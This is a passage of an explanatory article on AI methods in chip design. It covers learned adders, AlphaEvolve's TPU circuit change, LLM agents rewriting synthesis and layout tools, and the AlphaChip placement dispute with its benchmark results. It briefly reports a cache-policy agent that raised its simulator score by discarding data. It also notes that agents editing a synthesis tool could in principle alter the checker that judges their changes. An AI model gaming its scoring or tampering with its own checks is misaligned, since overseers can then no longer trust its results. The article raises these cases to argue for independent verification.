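In *PrefixGPT*, Ding, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, similar to a language model, on a million random adders, each written as a list of grid positions. The network writes new adders one node at a time, and a filter blocks any choice that would make an adder invalid, so they need no repair. Reinforcement learning then steers the network towards small, fast designs. All this ran on one consumer graphics card. The researchers allowed each method 100,000 evaluations per trial. PrefixGPT's best 48-bit adder had an area-delay product (area multiplied by delay) 15.1% lower than PrefixRL's best and 7.7% lower than that of ArithTree, a tree-search method from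 2024. PrefixRL might have done better with more evaluations, since NVIDIA's own 64-bit runs took about five times as many steps.

*PrefixAgent* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fine-tuned language model to design adders. The model first groups the columns for the final carry, which depends on all of them. At 16 bits, this reduces the number of possible designs from about 10⁴⁸ to 10⁶. Software fills in the nodes for the other carries, and the model then uses timing reports to choose local changes. The model can handle new widths, arrival times and speed targets without retraining, although the team tested only one width that was missing from the training data.

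Zuo and colleagues also compared PrefixAgent's adders with a commercial tool's in a 32-nanometre process and found them 3–6% smaller at almost the same delay. The gain is much smaller than NVIDIA's 25%, but the two teams used different manufacturing processes and timing requirements, and possibly different tools.

Arrival times matter most inside multipliers. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers produces 64 one-bit partial products. A compressor tree reduces these to two rows, using small adders that turn three bits into two. A prefix adder then sums the two rows. The middle columns have the most bits to reduce, so their results usually reach the prefix adder last. A fused multiply-and-add unit also feeds c, the number being added, into the compressor tree.

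*AC-Refiner* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2025) encodes compressor trees and adders as images and generates new ones with a diffusion model, a network that creates images by gradually removing noise. A second network predicts each design's area and delay, and these predictions guide the process towards smaller, faster circuits. The resulting multipliers had up to 15% less delay and up to 10% less area than those from earlier methods.

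### AlphaEvolve and Google's TPU

AlphaEvolve, the tool behind ArchAgent's cache policies, works on Verilog instead of a graph. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the tool removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices in the TPU, Google's AI chip. Bits can be unnecessary because they are always 0. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits in 9 bits, so a circuit that stored it in 12 bits would have three unnecessary ones.

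Google required the new version to pass "robust verification methods", and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct before adding it to an upcoming chip. Google did not say whether the checks included a formal proof of equivalence, or how much area and power the change saved. The final chip may have gained little, because Google's synthesis tools independently found the same improvement, but making the change in Verilog lets engineers read and review it earlier.

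A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing next-generation TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of its circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google included it in the silicon. Google again gave no measurements, and it is unclear whether Dean meant the 2025 circuit.

### Choosing the order of rewrites

Logic synthesis has to improve whatever circuit the RTL describes, including the irregular control logic that makes up much of a processor. The tool repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. For example, it can replace (a and b) or (a and c), which needs three gates, with a and (b or c), which needs two. Other commands shorten long chains of gates or reuse an existing signal. Finally, the tool maps the logic to standard cells.

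The order of these commands matters because one rewrite can create or destroy an opportunity for another. Seven commands over 20 steps allow 7²⁰ (about 8 × 10¹⁶) possible sequences, and the best one varies by circuit. Engineers often use a fixed recipe that works reasonably well on most designs.

Researchers have long tried to learn better command sequences. DRiLLS used reinforcement learning and BOiLS used Bayesian optimisation, while *SKILL* (2026) uses an LLM agent instead. In *SynAct* (2026), an agent runs one command, reads the tool's reports on the changed netlist and chooses the next, until it reaches the target or runs out of budget. The agent can therefore respond to a particular circuit's problems, but it has to repeat the process for each new circuit.

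### Agents that rewrite the synthesis tool

Improving the tool itself avoids that repetition. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) had LLM agents rewrite ABC, the most widely used open-source program for logic synthesis research. Their version has 1.2 million lines of code and includes earlier researchers' extensions, such as FlowTune, which learns a good sequence of commands for each circuit. One agent worked on the code for choosing the command sequence, another on the rewriting commands, and a third on mapping to standard cells. All used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

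After each change, the system compiled ABC and ran it on benchmark circuits. It checked that every optimised circuit was equivalent to the original, and only then measured area and timing. If the results improved, it kept the change. Each cycle took two to three hours on 87 computers, and model fees for the whole project were about $2,400.

| Version of ABC | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
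| Original | 1.21 |
| With earlier extensions (the baseline) | 1.00 |
| Baseline with evolved sequence selection | 0.962 |
| Baseline with evolved rewriting | 0.957 |
| Baseline with evolved mapping | 0.988 |
| Baseline with all three | 0.917 |

The agents' three changes together lowered the area-delay product by about 8.3%, or about 4% each for area and delay if both fell equally. The changes overlapped only slightly, since independent gains would have lowered the product by about 9%. The earlier extensions had already improved the score by 17%, so a comparison with the original ABC would have made the agents look much more effective than they were.

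Yu and Ren measured the gain on the same benchmark suites that guided the search, so it may be smaller on other circuits. They did not compare the result with a commercial tool. The agents were good at adjusting thresholds and refining existing methods, but their attempts at entirely new algorithms more often crashed or produced incorrect logic.

### Exact checks and fast scores

The equivalence checkers that make this layer suitable for automated search often rely on a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can ever be true. The solver looks for inputs that make two circuits' outputs differ, and if it proves none exist, the circuits are equivalent. AI may improve this step too. Yu and Ren built on SATLUTION, an earlier NVIDIA project in which agents evolved SAT solvers that beat the human-designed winners of an international competition.

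ArchAgent's simulator had no such check, which is why a cache policy could raise its score by discarding data. Some risk remains even with a proof. Yu and Ren used ABC's own equivalence checker while agents were editing other parts of ABC, so a separate copy that the agents could not change would be safer. Proofs can also take very long for some circuits, especially wide multipliers. The proof is harder still if a tool moves registers. Yu and Ren's agents left registers in place, so the checker could treat the logic between them as a separate problem.

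Scoring a circuit is also fast. One machine could score about 1,200 of PrefixRL's 64-bit adders in the 12 hours that one full cache simulation can take. These scores are less accurate than measurements of a finished layout.

### Small blocks on a large chip

If a block takes up 2% of a chip and AI makes it 25% smaller, the chip shrinks by only 0.5%. The AI-designed circuits in Hopper probably occupy much less than 2%. NVIDIA reports an area of 31.4 square micrometres for one of its 64-bit adders. If all 13,000 instances were that size, they would cover about 0.4 mm² of the 814 mm² chip, or 0.05%.

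Arithmetic takes up more of an AI accelerator, but the gain from a better adder still shrinks as the block around it grows. Zuo and colleagues put their adders into an array of 256 multiply-and-add units. With a commercial layout flow, the array became 2.4% smaller for 8-bit numbers and 1.6% smaller for 16-bit numbers, and its delay fell by less than 1% in both cases. With open-source tools, the area savings were 0.9% and 2.9%, and delay fell by 7% and 10%. A better adder may help more when the existing tools are weaker.

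A faster adder raises the clock speed only if it is on the chip's slowest path. Elsewhere, designers can save area and power by using the smallest adder that meets the timing requirement.

Better general synthesis could affect far more of the chip, because nearly all its digital logic passes through synthesis tools, but it would not improve memory macros. The 8% and 10% area reductions reported for Jalapeño, a chip discussed later, also need to be weighted by the share of the chip they apply to.

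## Does AI place the blocks of a chip better than existing software?

In 2021, Google researchers reported that a neural network could place the macros (large blocks such as memories) in parts of Google's AI chips in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those that engineers had spent months on. Google has since used the method in several chips. On open designs, however, a commercial tool has produced layouts with 9–34% less wire than the method's, taking at most two hours for each.

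### Scoring a placement

One block of a large chip can contain a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Macro placement positions the macros so that none overlap, and the standard cells and wires then have to fit around them. A poor placement can leave too little room for wires or make some wires so long that signals arrive late. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) report that engineers wait up to 72 hours for their tools to evaluate one placement, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, the paper that introduced Google's method. Engineers can't try every placement, because 1,000 components on a grid of 1,000 positions have more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible arrangements.

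A search needs a faster score, which usually starts with half-perimeter wire length. This estimates the wire needed to connect a set of pins, called a net, as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them. For example, if a net has pins at (10, 20), (50, 30) and (30, 80), measured in micrometres, the rectangle is 50 − 10 = 40 wide and 80 − 20 = 60 high, so the estimate is 100 micrometres. Because chip wires run horizontally and vertically, that is the least wire that could connect these three pins. Moving the third pin's macro down by 20 micrometres would cut the estimate to 80. The estimate can be too low for nets with more pins, or for any net whose wires have to detour.

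If wire length were the only goal, the best layout would pack everything together and leave no room for the wires. Google's method therefore adds two penalties to the total for all the nets:

proxy cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion measures how much wiring is expected in the busiest parts of the layout relative to the space available for it, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues gave congestion and density each a weight of 0.5. One layout in their tests scored 0.066 for rescaled wire length, 1.053 for congestion and 0.755 for density, so its proxy cost was 0.066 + 0.5 × 1.053 + 0.5 × 0.755 = 0.970. Wire length made up only 7% of that total, and the formula does not include timing.

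### How AlphaChip learns to place macros

Google's method, which it later named AlphaChip, uses a neural network that works on graphs. Each point in the graph is a macro or a cluster of standard cells, described by a list of numbers. The network repeatedly updates each connection using the two points it joins, then each point using the average of its connections, so that each point's numbers come to reflect its surroundings in the circuit. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this network to predict the scores of 10,000 placements.

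AlphaChip then learns to place macros by reinforcement learning. It puts them on a grid one at a time, largest first, and a filter blocks any position that is already too full. After the last macro, a simpler program places the clusters of standard cells as if springs were pulling connected parts together. The network receives its reward, the negative of the proxy cost, only after this step. A block with 200 macros requires 200 choices but yields one score, so the network needs many attempts to learn which choices were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the method.

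So that AlphaChip wouldn't have to learn each block from scratch, the team pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPU chips. They then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours, using 16 GPUs.

The 2021 paper compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with those of Google's engineers and described AlphaChip's as superior or comparable in all key metrics, but the detailed results are more mixed. AlphaChip's worst timing violation was smaller on all five blocks, but the sum of its violations was larger on three. It used 2–6% less wire on three blocks and very slightly more on the other two. Its power use was lower on three blocks and higher on two.

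Mirhoseini and colleagues also tested RePlAce, an academic placer that ran in under an hour. It used less wire than AlphaChip on three blocks, but they judged three of its five layouts unusable because signals would arrive too late or the wiring was too congested.

### AlphaChip in Google's products

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Seven more went into Axion, a general-purpose processor. According to Google figures reported by The Decoder, AlphaChip's layouts used 3.2% less wire than those of Google's engineers in the v5e and 6.2% less in Trillium. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

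Critics have suggested that Google might use its own method on unimportant blocks even if other methods are better. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust. Production use is good evidence that the layouts met Google's requirements, but weaker evidence that no other software would have done better. The wire savings were measured only against layouts made by people.

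### The dispute from 2022 to 2025

The argument began inside Google, where a second group of researchers, with outside co-authors, wrote a paper called *Stronger Baselines* in 2022. It tested AlphaChip's method against an improved version of simulated annealing, the technique Intel had used to place the cells of the 386. Igor Markov, one of the outside co-authors, reports in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that annealing typically gave better results in less time. Google declined to publish the study. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found the study's conclusions unsupported. They also say that their own scripts produced much better AlphaChip results, which beat the annealing results.

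Google also fired an engineer who had challenged the work, and he sued for wrongful dismissal, alleging fraud. Goldie and colleagues respond that he told a company investigator he had no evidence of fraud.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an outside replication of Google's method, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They reconstructed the parts missing from Google's public code and ran it on open designs. Annealing, a commercial tool and human designers all did better than Google's method. In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the 2021 paper warning that its performance claims were in question. The journal withdrew Kahng's admiring commentary on the paper the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

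Markov (2023) combined the two studies into a broader critique, *The False Dawn*, and a computing magazine published a revised version in November 2024. He accused the *Nature* paper of selective reporting and other serious errors. Goldie and colleagues object that he did not disclose his part in *Stronger Baselines* or his job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The magazine's publisher has since attached an expression of concern to his article while it investigates the content and disclosures. People on both sides of the dispute have interests at stake. Kahng helped create RePlAce, and AlphaChip's lead authors went on to found Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design company.

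*Nature* finished its investigation in 2024, removed the warning, and published an addendum in which the AlphaChip team described its method more fully. Google also released a pre-trained version of the network. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's conclusion that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum answered none of his major concerns. The addendum did not include the results on public benchmarks that critics had been requesting for years.

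*That Chip Has Sailed* followed in November 2024 and listed faults in the San Diego replication. The San Diego team then reran its experiments with the newer AlphaChip and stronger competitors, and a journal accepted the updated assessment in December 2025.

### Which objections has the evidence settled?

The 2023 replication trained AlphaChip from scratch, which Goldie and colleagues compare to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, before it had seen a game of Go. The San Diego team answers that Google's instructions at the time said training from scratch would match the published results. For its update, the team used the network Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. On a 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, an open four-core processor, the pre-trained network needed 31% less wire than one trained from scratch. It also succeeded on two designs where training from scratch had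 failed. But the commercial tool still used less wire in all nine tests, which covered three designs in three manufacturing processes. That settles the objection for the network Google released. Google may have better ones, and they may do especially well on blocks that resemble their training data.

Lack of computing power is now unlikely to explain AlphaChip's losses. The 2023 replication used 26 processes to collect experience, compared with Google's 512, and eight GPUs, half as many as Google. The update used 256 processes and the same number of GPUs, but trained for twice as many rounds as Google suggests. On Google's public version of the Ariane processor, the San Diego team reached a proxy cost of 0.761, lower than the 0.787 from Google's published run.

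Critics also suspected that a commercial tool was responsible for some of AlphaChip's results. Google had used rough starting positions from the tool to group standard cells into clusters, a step missing from the 2021 paper, and the 2023 replication found that these positions shortened the wires by up to 10%. But when Goldie and colleagues removed the positions for one TPU block, the wires were slightly shorter. In the update, AlphaChip also used 3–7% less wire on Ariane when the positions were uninformative or absent. Each experiment covered a single design, but the evidence no longer suggests that AlphaChip depends on these positions.

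The complaint that Google compared AlphaChip with weak competitors has held up better. Google's annealing program used fewer kinds of move than the one in *Stronger Baselines*. In the update, a strong annealing program achieved a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine tests and used less wire in seven. A version of RePlAce newer than Google's used less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in six tests. Google's choice was reasonable, because its version was still current when it submitted the paper.

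Goldie and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years later. The San Diego team therefore ran the 2019 version of Cadence's commercial tool on a 7-nanometre version of Ariane. Its layout used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's. For that design at least, better software was on sale before Google's paper appeared.

Nobody outside Google can repeat the original experiments, because the TPU blocks are secret. Goldie and colleagues point to a follow-up with Google co-authors, *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reported better results than academic tools on public circuits. Markov counters that such benchmarks contain only a handful of macros each. The AlphaChip team complained in turn that San Diego did not supply the netlists for its 2023 tests despite repeated requests, but the data and scripts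 for the update are public.

Google's own comparison with commercial tools came out differently from San Diego's. In their reply to the 2023 replication, Goldie and colleagues cite a blind study from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Goldie's team says the tools' licences forbid publishing such comparisons openly. Outsiders cannot check the result because they don't have the layouts.

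### Results on open designs

The updated assessment carried every layout through routing before measuring it. These are the results for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process, where lower is better in every column:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (m) | Sum of timing violations (ns) | Power (mW) | Time for placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 4,569 | 64 hours |
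| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 4,512 | 11 hours |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 4,485 | 19 minutes |
| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 4,429 | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | 4,470 | under 12 hours |

Annealing has the best proxy cost but by far the largest timing violations, while the human layout has the worst proxy cost and the smallest violations.

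BlackParrot is an unfavourable case for AlphaChip. On the smaller Ariane, AlphaChip's total timing violations were lower than those of Cadence's tool in two of the three processes. Across all nine tests, Cadence's tool had the lower total in six. AlphaChip beat annealing on this measure in five tests according to the paper's table, or six according to its text. Timing results also vary a great deal by chance. In nine AlphaChip runs on the same version of Ariane, the total ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

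The methods differ in how freely they can revise a layout. AlphaChip cannot move a macro once it has placed it. Annealing keeps swapping and shifting macros, and the San Diego version runs 80 searches in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the best eight. RePlAce is an analytical placer, so it treats the layout as an equation and moves all the components at once. Components repel each other like electric charges in this equation, while their connections pull them together. Cadence's tool places macros and standard cells at the same time. Markov argues that better training cannot overcome the handicap of placing macros one by one on a coarse grid.

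AlphaChip also did worse than annealing on a larger block. The addendum mentions production blocks with more than 500 macros, so the San Diego team built an enlarged version of Ariane with 532. Annealing took 10 hours and AlphaChip took 189. By the half-perimeter estimate, the layout from annealing needed 12% less wire than AlphaChip's.

Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has tracked academic placers for over 20 years, also compared the methods on 18 chip designs. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Google's AlphaChip used on average 35% more wire than RePlAce, and simulated annealing used 17% more. Madden took the AlphaChip results from the San Diego team, so they are not from an independent run of the method.

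### When a better score gives a worse chip

The BlackParrot results raise the question of how well proxy cost predicts the quality of a finished layout. Cheng and colleagues compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane before and after routing. Their correlations imply that the layout with the lower proxy cost also had less wire in about 70% of pairs and lower power in about 66%. It had a smaller sum of timing violations in only about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

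Goldie and colleagues criticised an earlier version of this analysis for including only layouts with a low proxy cost. They also note that machine learning often relies on scores that correlate weakly with the real goal. The updated analysis has a similar cut-off, so the proxy cost may still help distinguish bad layouts from decent ones. But AlphaChip spends most of its time choosing among decent layouts, where the proxy cost is a poor guide to timing.

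ChiPBench, a benchmark that researchers in China released in 2024, uses several placers to take 20 open circuits from Verilog to a finished layout, then compares each placer's intermediate score with the final power, timing and area. Methods that led on the intermediate scores often had disappointing final results. According to Markov, the learned placers ranked behind RePlAce, its GPU-based relative DREAMPlace, and AutoDMP, which automatically tunes DREAMPlace's settings. The comparison covers learned methods other than AlphaChip, which the researchers could not reproduce, and only seven of the 20 circuits contain macros.

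### Newer learned placers

Many learned placers still train on estimated wire length. *DiversePlace* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, explains that routing a layout and checking its timing take too long to repeat throughout training. Some researchers are trying to replace or supplement this estimate. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* learns a reward from layouts made by human experts, assuming these reflect concerns such as power delivery that a wire-length formula leaves out.

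Diffusion models start with random positions and gradually move the components into a layout, so each macro's position can still change in response to the others. *EGGPlacer* (2026) measures physical objectives on the partly formed layout and uses them to guide the next step. This gives the model feedback long before the layout is complete, while AlphaChip gets feedback only after placing the last macro.

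Language models mostly guide other placers. *Order Matters* (2026) uses evolutionary search with an LLM to find a better order for placing the macros, and a simple program then puts each one where it adds the least wire. In *See it to Place it* (2026), a model that can interpret images suggests a region for a macro, and a conventional or learned placer picks the exact spot. *MAGE* (2026) instead lets a group of agents make the placement decisions directly, following six principles for imitating human layouts. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) uses evolutionary search without a language model. It first looks for a good overall arrangement and then adjusts the macros that matter most.

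These ideas address weaknesses in AlphaChip, but a placer has not been shown to improve chips until it beats current commercial software on a modern design, with results measured after routing. Cheng and colleagues found that most tests of the learned placers published after AlphaChip used old contest circuits and did not measure the routed layout.

### Design time and chip quality

Google's six-hour figure covers only the final training on one block. It excludes 48 hours of pre-training, though one pre-trained network can be used for many blocks. The months that engineers needed included many rounds of feedback from layout tools, and Markov notes that the paper leaves unclear whether that time also included changes to the design. The human experts in the San Diego tests took less than 12 hours per design.

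AlphaChip may well have saved Google's engineers time compared with placing macros by hand. But in the nine open tests it ran for 36 to 113 hours, while Cadence's tool took between two minutes and two hours. The San Diego team estimates that AlphaChip took 2.6 times as long on its computers as it would have on Google's, but even at Google's speed it would have been much slower than Cadence's tool. Google says AlphaChip speeds up the design cycle, but does not say how much sooner any TPU reached the factory. The evidence therefore does not show that learned placement shortens design time compared with good existing software.

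AlphaChip has produced layouts good enough for several generations of Google's TPU, and by Google's figures they need less wire than its engineers' layouts. On open designs, commercial software clearly beats AlphaChip on wire length and beats it by less on timing. Even large reductions in wire have a modest effect on power. For BlackParrot in a 12-nanometre process, Cadence's layout used 34% less wire than AlphaChip's but only 5% less power. If the same ratio held for Trillium, its 6.2% reduction in wire would cut the power of the affected blocks by about 1%.

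## What can AI do in the rest of physical layout?

After the macros are placed, software positions the standard cells, builds the clock network, routes the wires and repairs whatever fails the final checks. AI can tune this software's settings and, more recently, rewrite its code. Most gains are a few percent, because the existing software is already good. Analog layout is far less automated, and the best general-purpose agent now produces an acceptable layout about 70% of the time.

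### Thousands of settings

Every step of a layout flow has its own settings, and a full flow has thousands. One controls how much of the core area the cells fill. Packing cells more tightly shrinks the chip and shortens the wires, until the router runs out of room and has to use longer routes. Others set the target clock period, the spacing around cells and the size of each cluster in the clock tree. *Large Language Models in Physical Design* (Wu, Dey et al., 2026) explains that settings chosen for one design rarely suit the next. Engineers therefore run the flow, read the reports, adjust the settings and run it again.

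Twelve settings with five possible values each allow about 244 million combinations. At half an hour per run, one computer would need about 14,000 years to try them all. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer runs because it uses a statistical model to predict the result of each untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is. It then commonly chooses the combination with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero improvement.

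Suppose the best layout so far has 100 metres of wire. One combination is almost certain to give 99 metres, an expected improvement of 1 metre. Another has an even chance of giving 94 or 108 metres, so its expected improvement is half of 6, or 3 metres. The optimiser tries the riskier one next, even though its average result of 101 metres is worse than the current best.

*ORFS-agent* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to run this search. The agent starts up to 25 runs of OpenROAD's flow in parallel and reads the results. It can then use Bayesian optimisation to propose a few hundred new combinations of settings, and pick a varied set of them for the next batch. If a run hits its time limit, the agent uses the wire length estimated after the clock-tree step instead. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, the agent can also read the tools' logs, use background knowledge about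 each setting and follow a goal written in English.

The team tested the agent on three small circuits in two manufacturing processes. When tuning 12 settings, it beat OR-AutoTuner, which uses Bayesian optimisation, by up to 1.0% on wire length, 1.3% on clock period and 2.7% on a combination of the two, with 40% fewer iterations. *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version was about 2% behind the tuner after 600 iterations, compared with the tuner's 1,000. The improvement came from newer language models.

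These models also optimized more aggressively for the stated goal. When told only to shorten the wires, they sometimes allowed the clock period to increase, so a user has to specify which losses are acceptable. Web search improved the early results but made the final combined score about 0.6% worse. Some searches found the ORFS-agent paper itself.

A tuner can also use the order of the steps. *Phase-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search with LLM-Guided Proposal for Multi-Objective Physical Design* (2026) organises the search as a tree that follows the phases of the flow and uses early outcomes to decide which branches get more runs. On average, it matched the best competing method with 47% of the evaluation budget.

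The commercial tuners DSO.ai, from Synopsys, and Cerebrus, from Cadence, both use Bayesian optimisation, according to the ORFS-agent paper. Tom's Hardware reports that chip companies have used DSO.ai for more than 100 production tape-outs, and that Synopsys credits it with more than tripling productivity and cutting power by up to 25% for customers including STMicroelectronics and SK hynix. The tape-outs show that customers trust the tool with real products. Synopsys's figures are weaker evidence because they come from the seller, and "up to" describes the best case. Tripled productivity may also mean that an engineer tried three times as many settings, rather than finishing the chip in a third of the time. Independent measurements are scarce, perhaps because of the tools' licence terms.

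### Agents that rewrite the layout tools

Tuning can only change what the settings control. A placer that does too little to avoid crowding needs different code, and an agent can write that code for OpenROAD because it is open source. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (Ghose, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with little human help.

OpenROAD has millions of lines of code and patchy documentation, so the system first maps which functions call which others and writes a short summary of each part. It uses these summaries and research papers to plan a change, finds the files involved, edits them, compiles the program and runs it on test designs. Quick runs that stop after global routing filter out poor ideas, and the promising ones go through the full flow.

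A change can easily improve one measure and damage another. The system rejects any change that fails to compile, fails a test, causes new violations of the factory's geometric rules or worsens the slowest path beyond a set limit. A change that passes must also improve a combined score for wiring, density and timing. Otherwise the system restores the old code and records the failure for the next plan.

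The team ran three experiments, each with a different goal, and each produced one change to the code that applied to every design:

| Goal | Tests | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter wires | 12 | 2.1% less wire on average, ranging from 6.0% less to 1.9% more | No visible loss of speed, power or area |
| Faster clock | 4 | Clock period 1.4–10.0% shorter | None reported |
| Lower power | 9 | 1.9–19.4% less power | Clock period 1.3–9.8% longer |

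The change meant to shorten wires lets the placer accept a slightly longer estimated wire length if that relieves a crowded area, because wires in crowded areas have to detour. The largest timing gain was on a version of the Ariane processor, whose clock speed rose from about 265 to 293 MHz.

Some of the power savings were too small to justify the loss of speed. On an encryption circuit in a 7-nanometre process, the new code saved 1.9% of the power but lengthened the clock period by 9.8%. On the Ibex processor in a 130-nanometre process, it saved 19.4% and lengthened the period by 4.4%, a trade-off many designers would accept. The researchers did not combine the three changes or compare them with commercial tools, which may already use similar methods.

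AI's changes can also make design tools slower. In one case study in *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D*, an agent found a better order for the operations that OpenROAD uses to refine cell positions. The new order cut estimated wire length by 2.7% on average, but on one design the step took 172 seconds instead of 13. Another agent wrote over 600 lines of C++ for a new way of reordering cells. This method reduced wire length by at most about 0.5%, but usually ran slightly faster than the original.

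Agents had more success speeding up partitioning, which divides a netlist into parts with as few connections between them as possible. For a circuit with 10 million components, the improved program took two minutes to find a two-way split with 6% fewer connections than the one the original took over an hour to find. It was also much faster at finding a three-way split, but that split had 4% more connections than the original's.

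### A router for each design

*GR-Evolve* (Jafri and Chhabria, 2026) uses an agent to adapt the global router to one design at a time, whereas a general-purpose tool has to work reasonably well on every chip. The agent started from one of three open-source routers, changed the code up to 75 times and measured the wire length after detailed routing each time. Its changes ranged from under 100 lines to more than 5,000.

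The best result was 8.7% less wire, for a processor in a 45-nanometre process. In the 7-nanometre process, none of the 15 combinations of router and design improved by more than 1.1%, and two did not improve at all. These percentages compare each new router only with the one it came from. On the 45-nanometre encryption circuit, the agent improved CUGR, one of the three routers, by 2–3%, but switching to unmodified FastRoute, another of the three, would have saved more wire.

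Measuring after detailed routing proved important. For one image-compression circuit, a rewritten router seemed to save 4.8% of the wire in global routing, but the finished layout used 0.01% more wire. Measuring this way slows the search, since each attempt takes from a few minutes to an hour and a full search can last days. A design team would have to weigh that time against a gain that may be under 1%.

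Code changes also need stricter checks than changes to settings. Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026), in *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer*, warn that a patch can compile and improve the layout but still make the program unsafe, for example by mishandling memory. For some edits, their system must also state a property the code has to preserve, and it accepts the edit only if a proof checker confirms that property. These proofs cover only narrow numerical properties, so a large program could still go wrong in other ways.

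Agents could waste less effort if they had a record of why earlier changes helped. The system in *From Tool Invocation to Source-Mechanism Exploration* (2026) keeps evidence about individual mechanisms so that later agents can refine or combine those mechanisms.

### Cells, factory rules and masks

A standard cell may contain only a few transistors, but a chip can use it millions of times, so a small improvement adds up. Drawing a cell is hard because the transistors have to fit into a row of fixed height with room for the wires between them, and the layout has to meet the factory's rules.

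NVIDIA automated much of this work in 2021 with NVCell, which used reinforcement learning to fix rule violations during routing. Its layouts were at least as small as the existing ones for over 90% of the single-row cells in an industrial library.

A newer NVIDIA agent uses a language model to decide which transistors to place close together. It reads the connections, proposes groups, checks the resulting layout and revises the groups if the wires do not fit. NVIDIA reports cells up to 19.4% smaller than those from an earlier neural network for grouping, and 23.5% more layouts without errors. The tests covered sequential cells, which store bits, in a 2-nanometre process. If such cells filled 30% of a block and all shrank by 19.4%, the block could shrink by about 6%. The average saving is presumably smaller, and NVIDIA does not compare the new cells with hand-drawn ones.

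Engineers also have to turn the factory's rules, which come as text and drawings, into programs that find every violation in a layout. A rule might require two wires to be a certain distance apart, with exceptions for short or wide wires. NVIDIA's DRC-Coder splits this job between one agent that interprets the text and drawings and another that writes the program, tries it on sample layouts and fixes its mistakes.

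DRC-Coder wrote the code to check each design rule for a process below 3 nanometres in about four minutes, compared with weeks by hand. The code scored a perfect 1.000 on hundreds of test layouts using F1, which falls with every missed violation or false alarm. An unusual shape absent from those layouts could still expose an error. DRC-Coder saves time mainly when a factory introduces a new process, because many chips then use the same code.

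The layout needs one more change before the factory can print it. Light blurs the pattern on a mask, so sharp corners come out round and narrow lines can shrink or disappear. Optical proximity correction compensates by distorting the shapes on the mask. Software simulates the printed result, moves the edges of the shapes and repeats this across the whole chip, which takes an enormous amount of computation.

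In 2023 NVIDIA announced cuLitho, a software library that runs these calculations on GPUs up to 40 times as fast. That gain came from hardware and programming, not AI. A year later the company said that a generative model could double the new speed by producing a nearly correct mask, which conventional software then finishes. Mask correction happens after tape-out, so speeding it up shortens the wait for the chip but not its design time.

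### Why analog circuits resist automation

A digital circuit treats a voltage as 0 or 1, so a small disturbance usually does no harm. Analog circuits, such as amplifiers and voltage references, depend on the exact voltage, so their designers choose the size of each transistor instead of picking ready-made cells. Widening one transistor may increase an amplifier's gain but also its power use, and it can slow down another part of the circuit. Layout adds further errors, because the two halves of an amplifier may need to behave identically and a longer wire on one side can make them behave differently.

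*AUTOSIZER* (Yu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to narrow the search for transistor sizes. In one amplifier, four widths with nine possible values each give 6,561 combinations. The model fixed one width that it rated less important and chose four or five values for each of the others, which left 80 combinations. Conventional methods such as Bayesian optimisation then search this smaller set, with a circuit simulator scoring each candidate.

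The model may have left out the best sizes, so an outer loop checks the results. If the best candidates are all at the edge of a range, the loop widens the range. If progress stalls, it can let a previously fixed width vary.

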